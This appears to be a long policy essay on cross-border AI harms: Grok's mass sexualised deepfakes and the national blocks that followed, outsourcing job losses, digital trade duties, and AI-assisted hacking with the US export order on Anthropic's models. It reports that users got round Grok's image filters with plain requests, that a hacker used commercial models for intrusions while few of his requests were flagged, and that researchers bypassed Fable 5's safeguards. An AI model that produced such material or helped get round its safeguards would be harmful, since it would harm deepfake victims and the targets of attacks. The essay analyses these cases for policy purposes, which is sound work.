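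The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round Grok's safeguards with innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough. The large number of pictures supports that finding, since few casual users would have bothered to learn special wording.

### How many images there were

@Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

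The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised and applied that share to all 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its figure is higher mainly because it also counted men and children. The group counted images of people in swimwear and did not examine the original photographs or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who had agreed to be in them or had requested them.

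The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000. Vergnolle (2026) gives this figure as a minimum in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, but sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even 19,000 images would be abuse on an unusual scale. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

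### Three national blocks

On 8 January X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January because it found no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photographs of Indonesians. Malaysia followed a day later. Its regulator had sent the companies two notices, and they had replied that users could report offensive pictures. According to Newswav's *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok AI in Malaysia* (2026), the regulator objected that relying on user reports did not address the tool's design.

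On 14 January X announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also geoblocked the generation of such pictures "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The Philippines still blocked Grok two days later.

| Country | Block began | Access returned | What the companies offered |
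|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | From 1 February, under supervision | A written commitment to stronger safeguards and limits on some features |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Confirmation that the required security measures were in place |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | Removal of deepfake and pornographic features for the local market |

MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) reports Indonesia's terms, and Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports Malaysia's. The Philippine promise was the most specific, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes*, but it applied only to the Philippines.

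All three governments could act quickly because they had restricted websites before. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, points out that they already had the necessary laws and technical arrangements from earlier cases involving pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

### How a DNS block works

When someone opens grok.com, their phone or computer first looks up the numerical address of Grok's server in the domain name system (DNS), which works like a telephone directory for the internet. Most people use the directory run by their internet provider. In a DNS block, the government orders providers to return no address for the site, or the address of a warning page.

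The site keeps running, and the connection to it stays open. A user can reach the site by changing one setting so that the device uses another directory, such as Google's free one. A VPN also works, because the lookup then normally happens outside the provider's control.

This made Malaysia's block easy to evade, but a larger gap was that it left X open. According to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026), the government told internet providers to restrict Grok's website and apps. A DNS block applies to a whole domain name, and @Grok is an account on X's domain, so providers could not use DNS to block @Grok without blocking X. Malaysians could therefore still reach the version of Grok that had caused the scandal. Blocking all of X would have closed that gap, but it would also have blocked a great deal of ordinary conversation.

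### Whom a block protects

Suppose Grok users make 1,000 sexual deepfakes of Malaysians, 700 in Malaysia and 300 abroad (invented figures). If a quarter of use in Malaysia continues despite a block, the block prevents 525 deepfakes and 475 remain. It also prevents some deepfakes that Malaysians would have made of foreigners, so other countries benefit from the block too.

Pictures made abroad can reach Malaysia through X, a messaging app or a classmate who finds one online. A victim suffers much the same humiliation wherever the picture was made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Sweden's deputy prime minister was among the people depicted. A Swedish block on Grok could not have stopped a user in another country from making that picture.

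Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the pictures crossed a border, and the companies may not know either. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made with its separate app and website. A national block probably protects private people better than famous ones. Sexual deepfakes of private people are often made by classmates, colleagues or former partners, who probably live in the same country, while strangers around the world make them of politicians and singers.

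As with Sweden's block on office computers, people lose little from a block on Grok if they have a good substitute. They would lose much more if the government had to block X as well.

### What reduced the number of images

The clearest improvement followed the changes of 8 January. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on that day it had also stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. About half of the @Grok images that AI Forensics collected around the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

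The total number of images had fallen too. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, had made only 22% of the images before the change. If they kept making images at the same rate, the number showing people in minimal attire fell to about 4% of its earlier level. X Corp. itself told the commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say from what total.

xAI made changes two days before the first national block, so the blocks cannot have caused them. Fear of a block may have contributed, since Malaysia had sent its first notice on 3 January, but xAI was also under pressure from many other places. France had opened an investigation on 2 January, the European Commission had ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok, and India had demanded changes. On 12 January, before X's second announcement, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began an investigation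 that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or a court order blocking X, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). A company is likely to fear those penalties more than losing Grok users in Malaysia for twelve days. The timing suggests that combined pressure on one company did more than any single block, though the public outcry might have led xAI to act even without pressure from governments.

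The geoblock has the same weakness as a national block because it depends on where the user is. TechSpot (2026) reported that Grok does not make the forbidden pictures for users in Britain, but a user in a country without such a law could still ask for a picture of a British woman. The geoblock offers about as much protection as a national block and lets British users keep the rest of Grok.

Only the changes that xAI made for all users protect people from users abroad, and these worked unevenly. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its safeguards to the separate app and website on 14 January. Yet The Washington Times (2026) reported that a researcher at AI Forensics could still produce realistic nudity on Grok's website after the announcement. On 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the new restrictions did not apply to the app or website. The outside tests deserve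 more weight than xAI's description of its own safeguards. They suggest that xAI acted faster on the public pictures, which were embarrassing it, than on those that users made in private.

Removing pictures helped few victims. By 6 March X had taken down 126 posts following reports from users in Canada. It also blocked around 3,500 pieces of content after a warning from the Indian government, according to LexisNexis' *X ‘accepts its mistake’, assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). Both figures are tiny compared with the estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million pictures, though many of those pictures showed people outside Canada and India.

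### The Brussels effect

Foreign firms that want to sell in Europe may follow EU rules everywhere if making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. It matters for deepfakes because an EU rule that firms applied worldwide would also protect Europeans from deepfakes made by users in other countries.

The Grok case provides little evidence for Bradford's argument, which depends partly on products being difficult to divide between markets. A chatbot is easy to divide. X chose to introduce its geoblock only where the pictures were illegal, and xAI promised the Philippines a local version.

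The editing limit for all users looks more like the Brussels effect, but the EU had no specific ban on nudification tools in January. The Digital Services Act did apply to X, and the threat of a fine under it may have helped bring about the limit. Pressure from Britain, India, Malaysia and California may have helped too, so it is hard to attribute the limit to the EU.

OpenAI's response to Italy in 2023 is a better example, since Italy was enforcing an EU law and OpenAI extended some of its concessions beyond Europe. But those concessions, such as an online form for objections, were inexpensive. xAI has more to lose by removing sexual images everywhere, because it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025 and some subscribers presumably pay for it.

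### The EU ban on nudification apps

A better test of the Brussels effect began on 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on nudification apps started to apply. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

The ban covers sexual or intimate images made without the consent of the person shown, and child sexual abuse material. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market for making such material. It also may not sell a general tool without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system in their work. Breaking a ban in the Act can cost a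 company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The rule on safety measures matters most for Grok because xAI can present it as a general chatbot that some people misuse. The rule's effect will depend largely on which measures regulators consider reasonable. A filter that blocks the word "undress" is plainly too weak if users can ask for a bikini instead, but no filter stops every attempt.

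Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another AI rule or should have enforced those it had. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and in December Vergnolle still saw the case as a test of whether the EU could enforce that law. The criticism is fair for X, but in January the Act did not cover Grok's separate website and apps, as AI Forensics pointed out, so stricter enforcement on X would have left users another way to make the same pictures. Britain had a similar problem. Ofcom concluded that it had no power over xAI because of the kind of service Grok was, according to Sun (2026), *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation*.

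The ban can remove easy-to-use tools from the European market, but a provider that leaves Europe can keep operating elsewhere. Sun reports that three nudification services withdrew from Australia in June 2026 under pressure from its online safety regulator. Australians can no longer easily use those services on one another, but foreigners can still use them on Australians unless the providers also changed their products.

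### Canada's privacy findings

Canada tried to protect the people depicted through a privacy law that predates chatbots. On 11 June 2026 its privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken that law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. Under the law, a deepfake of an identifiable person counts as that person's personal information even though what it shows is false.

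The companies argued that users were responsible because they chose the photographs and wrote the requests. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada replied that the companies had built the tool, ran it as a business and collected what users gave it. This reasoning protects Canadians who have never used X or Grok. The commissioner also held that the law applied to the two American companies, even if they had no office in Canada, because they served Canadian customers and handled Canadians' data.

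The report also criticises xAI's preparation. In its privacy assessment, xAI considered that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a low risk. It did not consider that large numbers of users might make such images at once. xAI saw @Grok as just another way to reach the same features, so it did not assess it separately. This overlooked the main danger of @Grok, which was that it published its pictures automatically.

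The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, the image generator, until they could prove that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to annual outside audits and quarterly reports with statistics, which may eventually show whether the safeguards work. The commissioner cannot order a company to comply and would have to ask a court to do so. In June he considered the complaint unresolved.

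### Images made on a private computer

None of these measures does much to stop someone who makes the pictures at home. Open-weight image models run on an ordinary gaming computer, where no company sees the request. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to depict particular people, 96% of them women. Making a variant takes as few as 20 photographs.

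The EU ban applies to anyone who offers a nudification tool in Europe, even for free, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not extend to its bans. But the ban covers AI systems, and a general image model may not count as a system until someone builds an app around it. The Act also does not treat a person who uses AI privately as a deployer. Canada's law has a similar gap because it covers commercial activity, which does not include a teenager running a model on a home computer.

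Criminal law can apply to that teenager, though the police need to find out first. Under the EU's directive on violence against women, countries have to punish someone who makes such a picture only if that person then makes it widely accessible. AI Forensics wants to remove that condition, which would let the police act before a picture spreads. But it would not help much against an offender in a country that does not cooperate.

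Governments can also put pressure on the websites where people find these tools. Civitai, which hosted most of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues found, banned content depicting real people in May 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites a *404 Media* article that called the ban a major blow to the trade. Anyone who had already saved a variant could keep using it, but newcomers would have to look harder for one.

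Once a picture exists, the most useful measures work the same way wherever the picture came from. A victim can use a service called StopNCII to create a digital fingerprint of an image without uploading it. Participating platforms, including X, then block files that match. But the victim has to know that the picture exists, an altered copy may not match, and the scheme doesn't cover websites that haven't joined.

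The existence of private nudification tools is a poor reason not to act against public ones. Nudification software existed long before December 2025, but Grok made it available in one click to hundreds of millions of people and published the results. Many of those users would never have installed an image model. Easy-to-use tools also reappear in other forms. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh found that the problem on X went well beyond Grok and quoted a post that invited readers to see a neighbour without clothes.

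### Election deepfakes made abroad

An election deepfake made abroad is even harder for a country to avoid, because the people who make it may be working for a hostile government. In December 2025 Germany accused Russia of trying to influence that February's federal election through a campaign known as Storm-1516, which used deepfake videos, imitation news sites and invented witnesses. Russia denied this. Banning every video generator in Germany before the vote would have taken a tool away from German parties without hindering the people behind Storm-1516. Conditions on companies that sell video generators in Germany would not have helped much either, since a foreign state can use open-weight models or build its own. Germany's best chance was to get platforms to remove the videos and to warn voters quickly. Speed matters more here than with most deepfakes, because a correction after polling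 day cannot change anyone's vote. The German statement shows that the campaign existed, but not how many votes it changed, if any.

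## Job losses in countries that sell office services abroad

AI used abroad can also harm a country when nobody intends it. If an insurer in Ohio lets a chatbot answer calls that it used to send to Manila, the workers there may lose their jobs. The insurer has broken no law, and the Philippine government has no say in the decision.

### Two industries that depend on foreign customers

The Philippine outsourcing industry answers calls, processes claims and keeps accounts, mostly for foreign companies. It employed 1.9 million people in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026). About 1.68 million of them worked in contact centres and similar office services. India's technology industry is much larger and also writes and maintains software. The Indian figures below are estimates by the industry's trade body, Nasscom, taken from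 Dataquest's *Nasscom outlook* and Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026).

| | Philippines, 2025 | India, year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.9 million | 5.95 million |
| Growth in workers | 4% | 2.3% |
| Revenue | Just over $40 billion | $315 billion |
| Growth in revenue | 5% | 6.1% |
| Export revenue | Just over $40 billion | $246 billion |

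Inquirer's *IT-business process management revenues top $40B in 2025* (2026) describes the whole Philippine revenue figure as exports, so domestic sales are either very small or missing from the count. Exports make up 78% of the Indian industry's revenue. Nasscom puts the share at 83.5%, probably because it leaves some sales out of the total. The ten largest listed Indian IT companies depend even more on foreign customers, earning 95.5% of their sales in foreign currency, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). American customers are the largest buyers of India's software services exports, accounting for about half in the year to March 2025, according to KPMG (2026).

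These customers can cut their spending by automating a task themselves, so that a chatbot settles simple refunds and only the difficult cases reach a person. They can also keep the contract but demand a share of whatever the supplier saves by using AI. KPMG notes that clients increasingly want to pay for results, which hurts a supplier that used to charge for its workers' time. However, lower prices may persuade some clients to buy more.

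### What a ban in Manila could save

If an industry earns 90% of its revenue from exports, protecting the home market can shelter at most the other 10%. The limit is about 22% for the Indian industry as a whole and under 5% for its ten largest companies.

A hypothetical outsourcing firm in Manila has 1,000 workers, 900 of whom serve foreign clients. AI becomes able to do a fifth of the work, and the clients install it themselves. Without a ban, the firm loses 200 jobs, 180 on foreign contracts and 20 on Philippine ones. A perfectly enforced Philippine ban on AI would save the 20. But it would also stop the firm from using AI in its remaining foreign work, while rivals in Colombia or South Africa could use it to offer lower prices. If those rivals took a tenth of that work, the firm would lose another 72 jobs and end up with 52 fewer than it would have had without the ban.

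The government could avoid that loss by letting exporters use AI and restricting only what Philippine banks or phone companies buy. This would be an ordinary import barrier when the AI comes from abroad. It would still save only the 20 jobs, and everyone in the Philippines who calls a bank would help pay for them.

### Competition and pollution

Most economists would treat these job losses differently from smoke that drifts over a border, although both are spillovers. A factory that does not have to compensate its neighbours for the damage from its smoke pollutes too much, and that damage is a loss to the world. When a seller loses a customer to a cheaper rival, the customer gains. Economists call this effect on others through prices a pecuniary externality.

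Suppose the insurer in Ohio pays a Manila firm $10 million a year, of which $9 million goes on wages and $1 million is profit. Software could do the same job at a true cost of $6 million. If the insurer switches, it saves $4 million and the firm loses its $1 million profit. If the workers find other jobs that pay $7 million in total, they lose $2 million, and the world is $1 million better off. If their new jobs pay only $4 million, they lose $5 million and the world is $2 million worse off, although the insurer saves just as much.

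The case for leaving competition alone therefore depends on how well people recover from the losses it causes. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that effects working through prices can make an economy less efficient when some markets are missing. A call-centre worker in Cebu, for example, cannot buy insurance against their occupation disappearing.

Even so, it is hard to argue that the United States owes the Philippines compensation. Unlike people whose air is polluted, a supplier whose contract has ended has no claim to what it lost. Many Philippine call-centre jobs also replaced American ones, and few people think the Philippines owes the United States compensation for those. If companies had to compensate every supplier they left, competition would be nearly impossible.

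Within one country, the government can tax those who gain from a new technology and support those who lose. The Philippine government cannot tax what an insurer in Ohio saves by automating office work, so the usual promise that the winners could compensate the losers is less credible across a border. Rich countries may have good reason to help because the workers are poor and the gains are large. This is an argument for aid, but it does not show that the insurer is doing harm in the way a polluter does. It is also a weak basis for a treaty to limit automation, since the countries that would have to restrain themselves are the ones that save money.

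### What has happened to jobs so far

Neither industry had shrunk as of its latest annual count. Philippine contact centres and related services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, and the whole Indian industry expected to add 135,000 in the year to March 2026. Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* that the Philippine centres' trade group says AI is also creating new kinds of jobs there.

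If AI were already replacing many workers, revenue per worker should rise quickly. In the Philippines it rose by only about 1% in 2025. In India it rose by nearly 4%, and Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, acknowledged that revenue was growing faster than jobs, according to The Pioneer's *India FY26 tech revenues grow 6.1%, says Nasscom*. These figures are in current dollars, so prices and exchange rates affect them too.

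Slow growth at the large Indian outsourcing companies may not be evidence of harm from AI. Their combined revenue grew by 3.6% in the year to March 2026, while India's software services exports grew by 12.8%, according to the central bank. But their revenue had been falling relative to those exports since the year to March 2018, long before ChatGPT. Business Standard suggests another explanation, the rapid growth of offices that multinationals run for themselves in India. Work that moves from an outsourcing company to one of these offices stays in the country.

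Totals like these cannot show how many people the industries would have hired without AI. The Philippine economist JC Punongbayan makes this point in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) and reviews several studies that look at AI more directly.

The most relevant study, published by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond in 2025, followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Because it did so in stages, the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and less experienced workers gained most.

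A 15% productivity gain can destroy jobs or protect them. If all 1.68 million contact-centre workers became that much more productive and clients bought no more than before, the industry would need about 1.46 million workers, or 220,000 fewer. If lower prices led clients to buy 15% more, it would need the same number as now. The study did not measure which of these happens. It also tested an assistant from around the end of 2020 that helped workers answer customers, while current systems can handle many conversations without a person.

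American studies have had mixed results. In June 2026 Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment in the United States. A review by the International Labour Organization that month concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. In August a Stanford study of American payroll records through June found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The study calls this result descriptive and does not claim that AI caused the gap.

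American data can miss job losses in the Philippines, though. When an insurer in Ohio automates work it used to send abroad, American payrolls don't show the loss. The Stanford result is still a useful warning, because a contact centre could also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Young Filipinos looking for a first job would suffer first, and a count of existing workers does not include them.

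The Philippine trade body expects slower growth and in July 2026 cut its targets for 2028, citing AI and competition from other countries, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). It now expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion and a workforce of 1.85 million to 2.14 million, down from a target of 2.5 million workers. The cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan, since Punongbayan calculates that the old target would have required annual growth of about 9.6%, compared with the industry's 3.7% in 2025.

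Both scenarios imply that revenue per worker will rise by 11% to 12% between 2025 and 2028. They differ mainly in how much work the Philippines wins. In the worse scenario, revenue grows by 8% while the workforce falls by 50,000.

### Limits on offshoring in customer countries

The governments of customer countries have more influence over these contracts than the Philippine government does, but they use it to protect their own workers. A bipartisan American bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would deny some federal grants and loans to companies that move call centres abroad. It would also require companies to tell callers where the agent is and whether AI is being used, and to transfer them to an agent in the United States on request. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, has also proposed measures to bring call-centre work back to the United States.

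Such rules would hurt the Philippines even if they slowed automation in America, and they could speed it up instead. A company barred from using a cheap agent in Manila would have to choose between an expensive one in Ohio and software, and many would choose software. Punongbayan warns that even the prospect of restrictions could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines. Such delays would make it harder to tell how many jobs were lost because of AI itself.

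A rule that only required companies to disclose their use of AI would do less damage. It might even help Filipino workers if callers preferred to talk to people, unless the law also required companies to transfer those callers to an American.

### Retraining and transfers

A government can help its own workers regardless of what foreign clients decide. In November 2026 Nasscom asked India's government to back a three-year scheme to help technology firms develop AI services, retrain employees and create jobs, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*. Nasscom represents the companies that would receive the help, so its support is not evidence that the scheme would work. Nasscom says the industry has trained more than 2 million people in AI, but only 200,000 to 300,000 of them in advanced skills.

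Punongbayan wants governments to tie retraining courses to jobs that employers are trying to fill, and to judge the courses by whether trainees find work, keep it and earn more. He also wants firms to offer paid apprenticeships, because beginners have usually learned on the simple tasks that AI takes over first.

Some people will not find equally good work, and cash payments would help them without anyone having to guess which jobs will exist. Paying $3,000 a year to 50,000 people, the net fall in jobs in the Philippine industry's worse scenario, would cost $150 million a year, less than 0.4% of the industry's current revenue. The actual cost would be higher, because the number of people who lose jobs can far exceed the net fall. A levy on outsourcing firms could fund the payments, but it would raise the least money when firms lost contracts, which is when workers would most need help.

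### Duties on digital imports

Some developing countries would like to charge customs duties on what arrives over the internet, to raise money and protect their own digital firms. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promised not to charge such duties. This promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, was temporary, and ministers usually renewed it about every two years.

The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed in March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The United States wanted to extend it to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years, according to Jose's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). USTR, the American trade office, blamed those two countries for blocking a deal that 164 members supported, in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). Türkiye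 said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but a WTO meeting in October ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Many countries have nevertheless renewed the promise among themselves. Sixty-seven members adopted an e-commerce agreement that permanently bans such duties between them. The United States, India and others dispute its place in the WTO, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Another group, with 23 members by May, pledged not to impose such duties on one another from 8 May. Several countries have also promised the United States in separate trade deals never to charge them.

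Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. On the narrowest reading, it applied only to the signal, so a country could still tax the film or program the signal carried. Another reading included digital versions of things people once bought on paper or disc. The broadest reading covered everything sent electronically, including services. The European Union has long argued that customs duties do not apply to services. If so, the moratorium made no difference to services.

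Charging a duty would also be difficult. Officials would have to decide what had crossed the border, when, what it was worth and which country it came from. Indonesia created a customs category for software and other digital goods in 2018 but kept the duty at zero, and has since promised the United States to abolish the category.

Even a duty that worked would do little for a call centre in Manila, because when the insurer in Ohio buys a chatbot from a firm in California, nothing enters the Philippines for customs to tax. A Philippine duty would fall on Philippine buyers of foreign AI, including outsourcing firms that need it to keep their clients. The revenue could fund transfers, but a 10% duty would have to cover $1.5 billion of digital imports to raise the $150 million in the example above.

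Jose reports that in some economic models such duties raise little revenue, and consumption taxes that treat domestic and foreign sellers alike work better. The Philippines has charged value-added tax on foreign digital services since June 2025. Some developing countries prefer customs duties because their other taxes are hard to collect. American threats of retaliation have discouraged countries from imposing special taxes on large digital firms.

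If duties can apply to online services, the end of the moratorium lets India and the Philippines tax imports of those services, but it also lets other countries tax their exports. India long criticized the moratorium, yet it sold $203.7 billion of software services abroad in the year to March 2026. A 5% American duty on half of that would be about $5 billion a year.

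## AI-assisted hacking and the American export order of June 2026

Hackers can use AI against a country that has banned it, because the attacker chooses the tool. They intend harm, unlike an insurer in Ohio that automates its calls without meaning to harm anyone in Manila. The victim's country has little power to enforce its laws against an attacker abroad or the foreign company that supplies the AI. A ban can at most hinder hackers who live in the country, and they are already willing to break the law.

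### One hacker and at least 14 companies

In June 2026 the security firm OALABS Research published a report on a young man in Addis Ababa who had used AI to break into at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did much of the technical work that he apparently could not do himself, including collecting data from his victims.

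In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten of his requests as breaches of the providers' rules. Companies often pay professionals to attack their systems and find the weak points, and a professional's requests can look just like a criminal's. Uren concludes that a provider cannot tell the two apart without knowing what the user intends.

Banning both models in the victims' countries would not have hindered the hacker. The United States had more power over him because both providers are based there, but it may not keep that power for long. Uren believes the hacker could now carry out the same attacks with Qwen 3.6, a Chinese open-weight model.

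The evidence about this man is unusually good because OALABS had a copy of his working files. But this is one case, and he was careless, so it shows little about how often skilled hackers use AI or how they use it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much greater hacking ability, and decided not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, or software flaws that an attacker can use. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

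Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use. The 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all of them American. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access.

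Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model sound powerful. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, checked Anthropic's claims against the public evidence. It distinguished the skill of finding a vulnerability from that of writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

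The gain in finding vulnerabilities is less certain. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's money, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI still concluded that if such a model became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

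### Foreign requests for access

Foreign companies soon began asking for the model. By 17 April three Indian payment firms, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, wanted to test their own systems with it, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). In May officials of Japan's three largest banks met the visiting US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that he reacted favourably and that the Japanese government had also asked the US government to give the banks access.

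On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. Japan's minister for financial services said the same day that the Japanese government and some financial institutions were among them, as agreed with the US Treasury (Financial Services Agency, 2026). Access evidently depended on the American government as well as Anthropic. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access* relays a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the White House had opposed wider access. Officials were reportedly worried about security, and also that more users would leave too little computing power for the US government's own use of Mythos.

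### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, to a few Glasswing partners. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model unless it obtained a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed on, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

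The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. The administration feared that hostile users could do the same. The department's letter also relied on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

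Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In its later tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. One of these models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no American order could withdraw. The company argued that no provider could make safeguards impossible to bypass, so the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process with technical evidence.

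Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders can repeat its comparison with models that are on sale. If the comparison is right, attackers could already get most of what the order withheld. The government may still have had a reason to act before it knew how far the bypass went, because a more serious bypass could have exposed Mythos's full abilities to the public.

Some observers saw the order as another punishment for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

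### Who lost access and who got it back

The shutdown affected some users more than others. Cisco and Dragos, two American companies, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that it would not get access. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

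On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees. Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government could therefore influence access to a model without a formal order.

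The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models and prompt warnings about serious misuse, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

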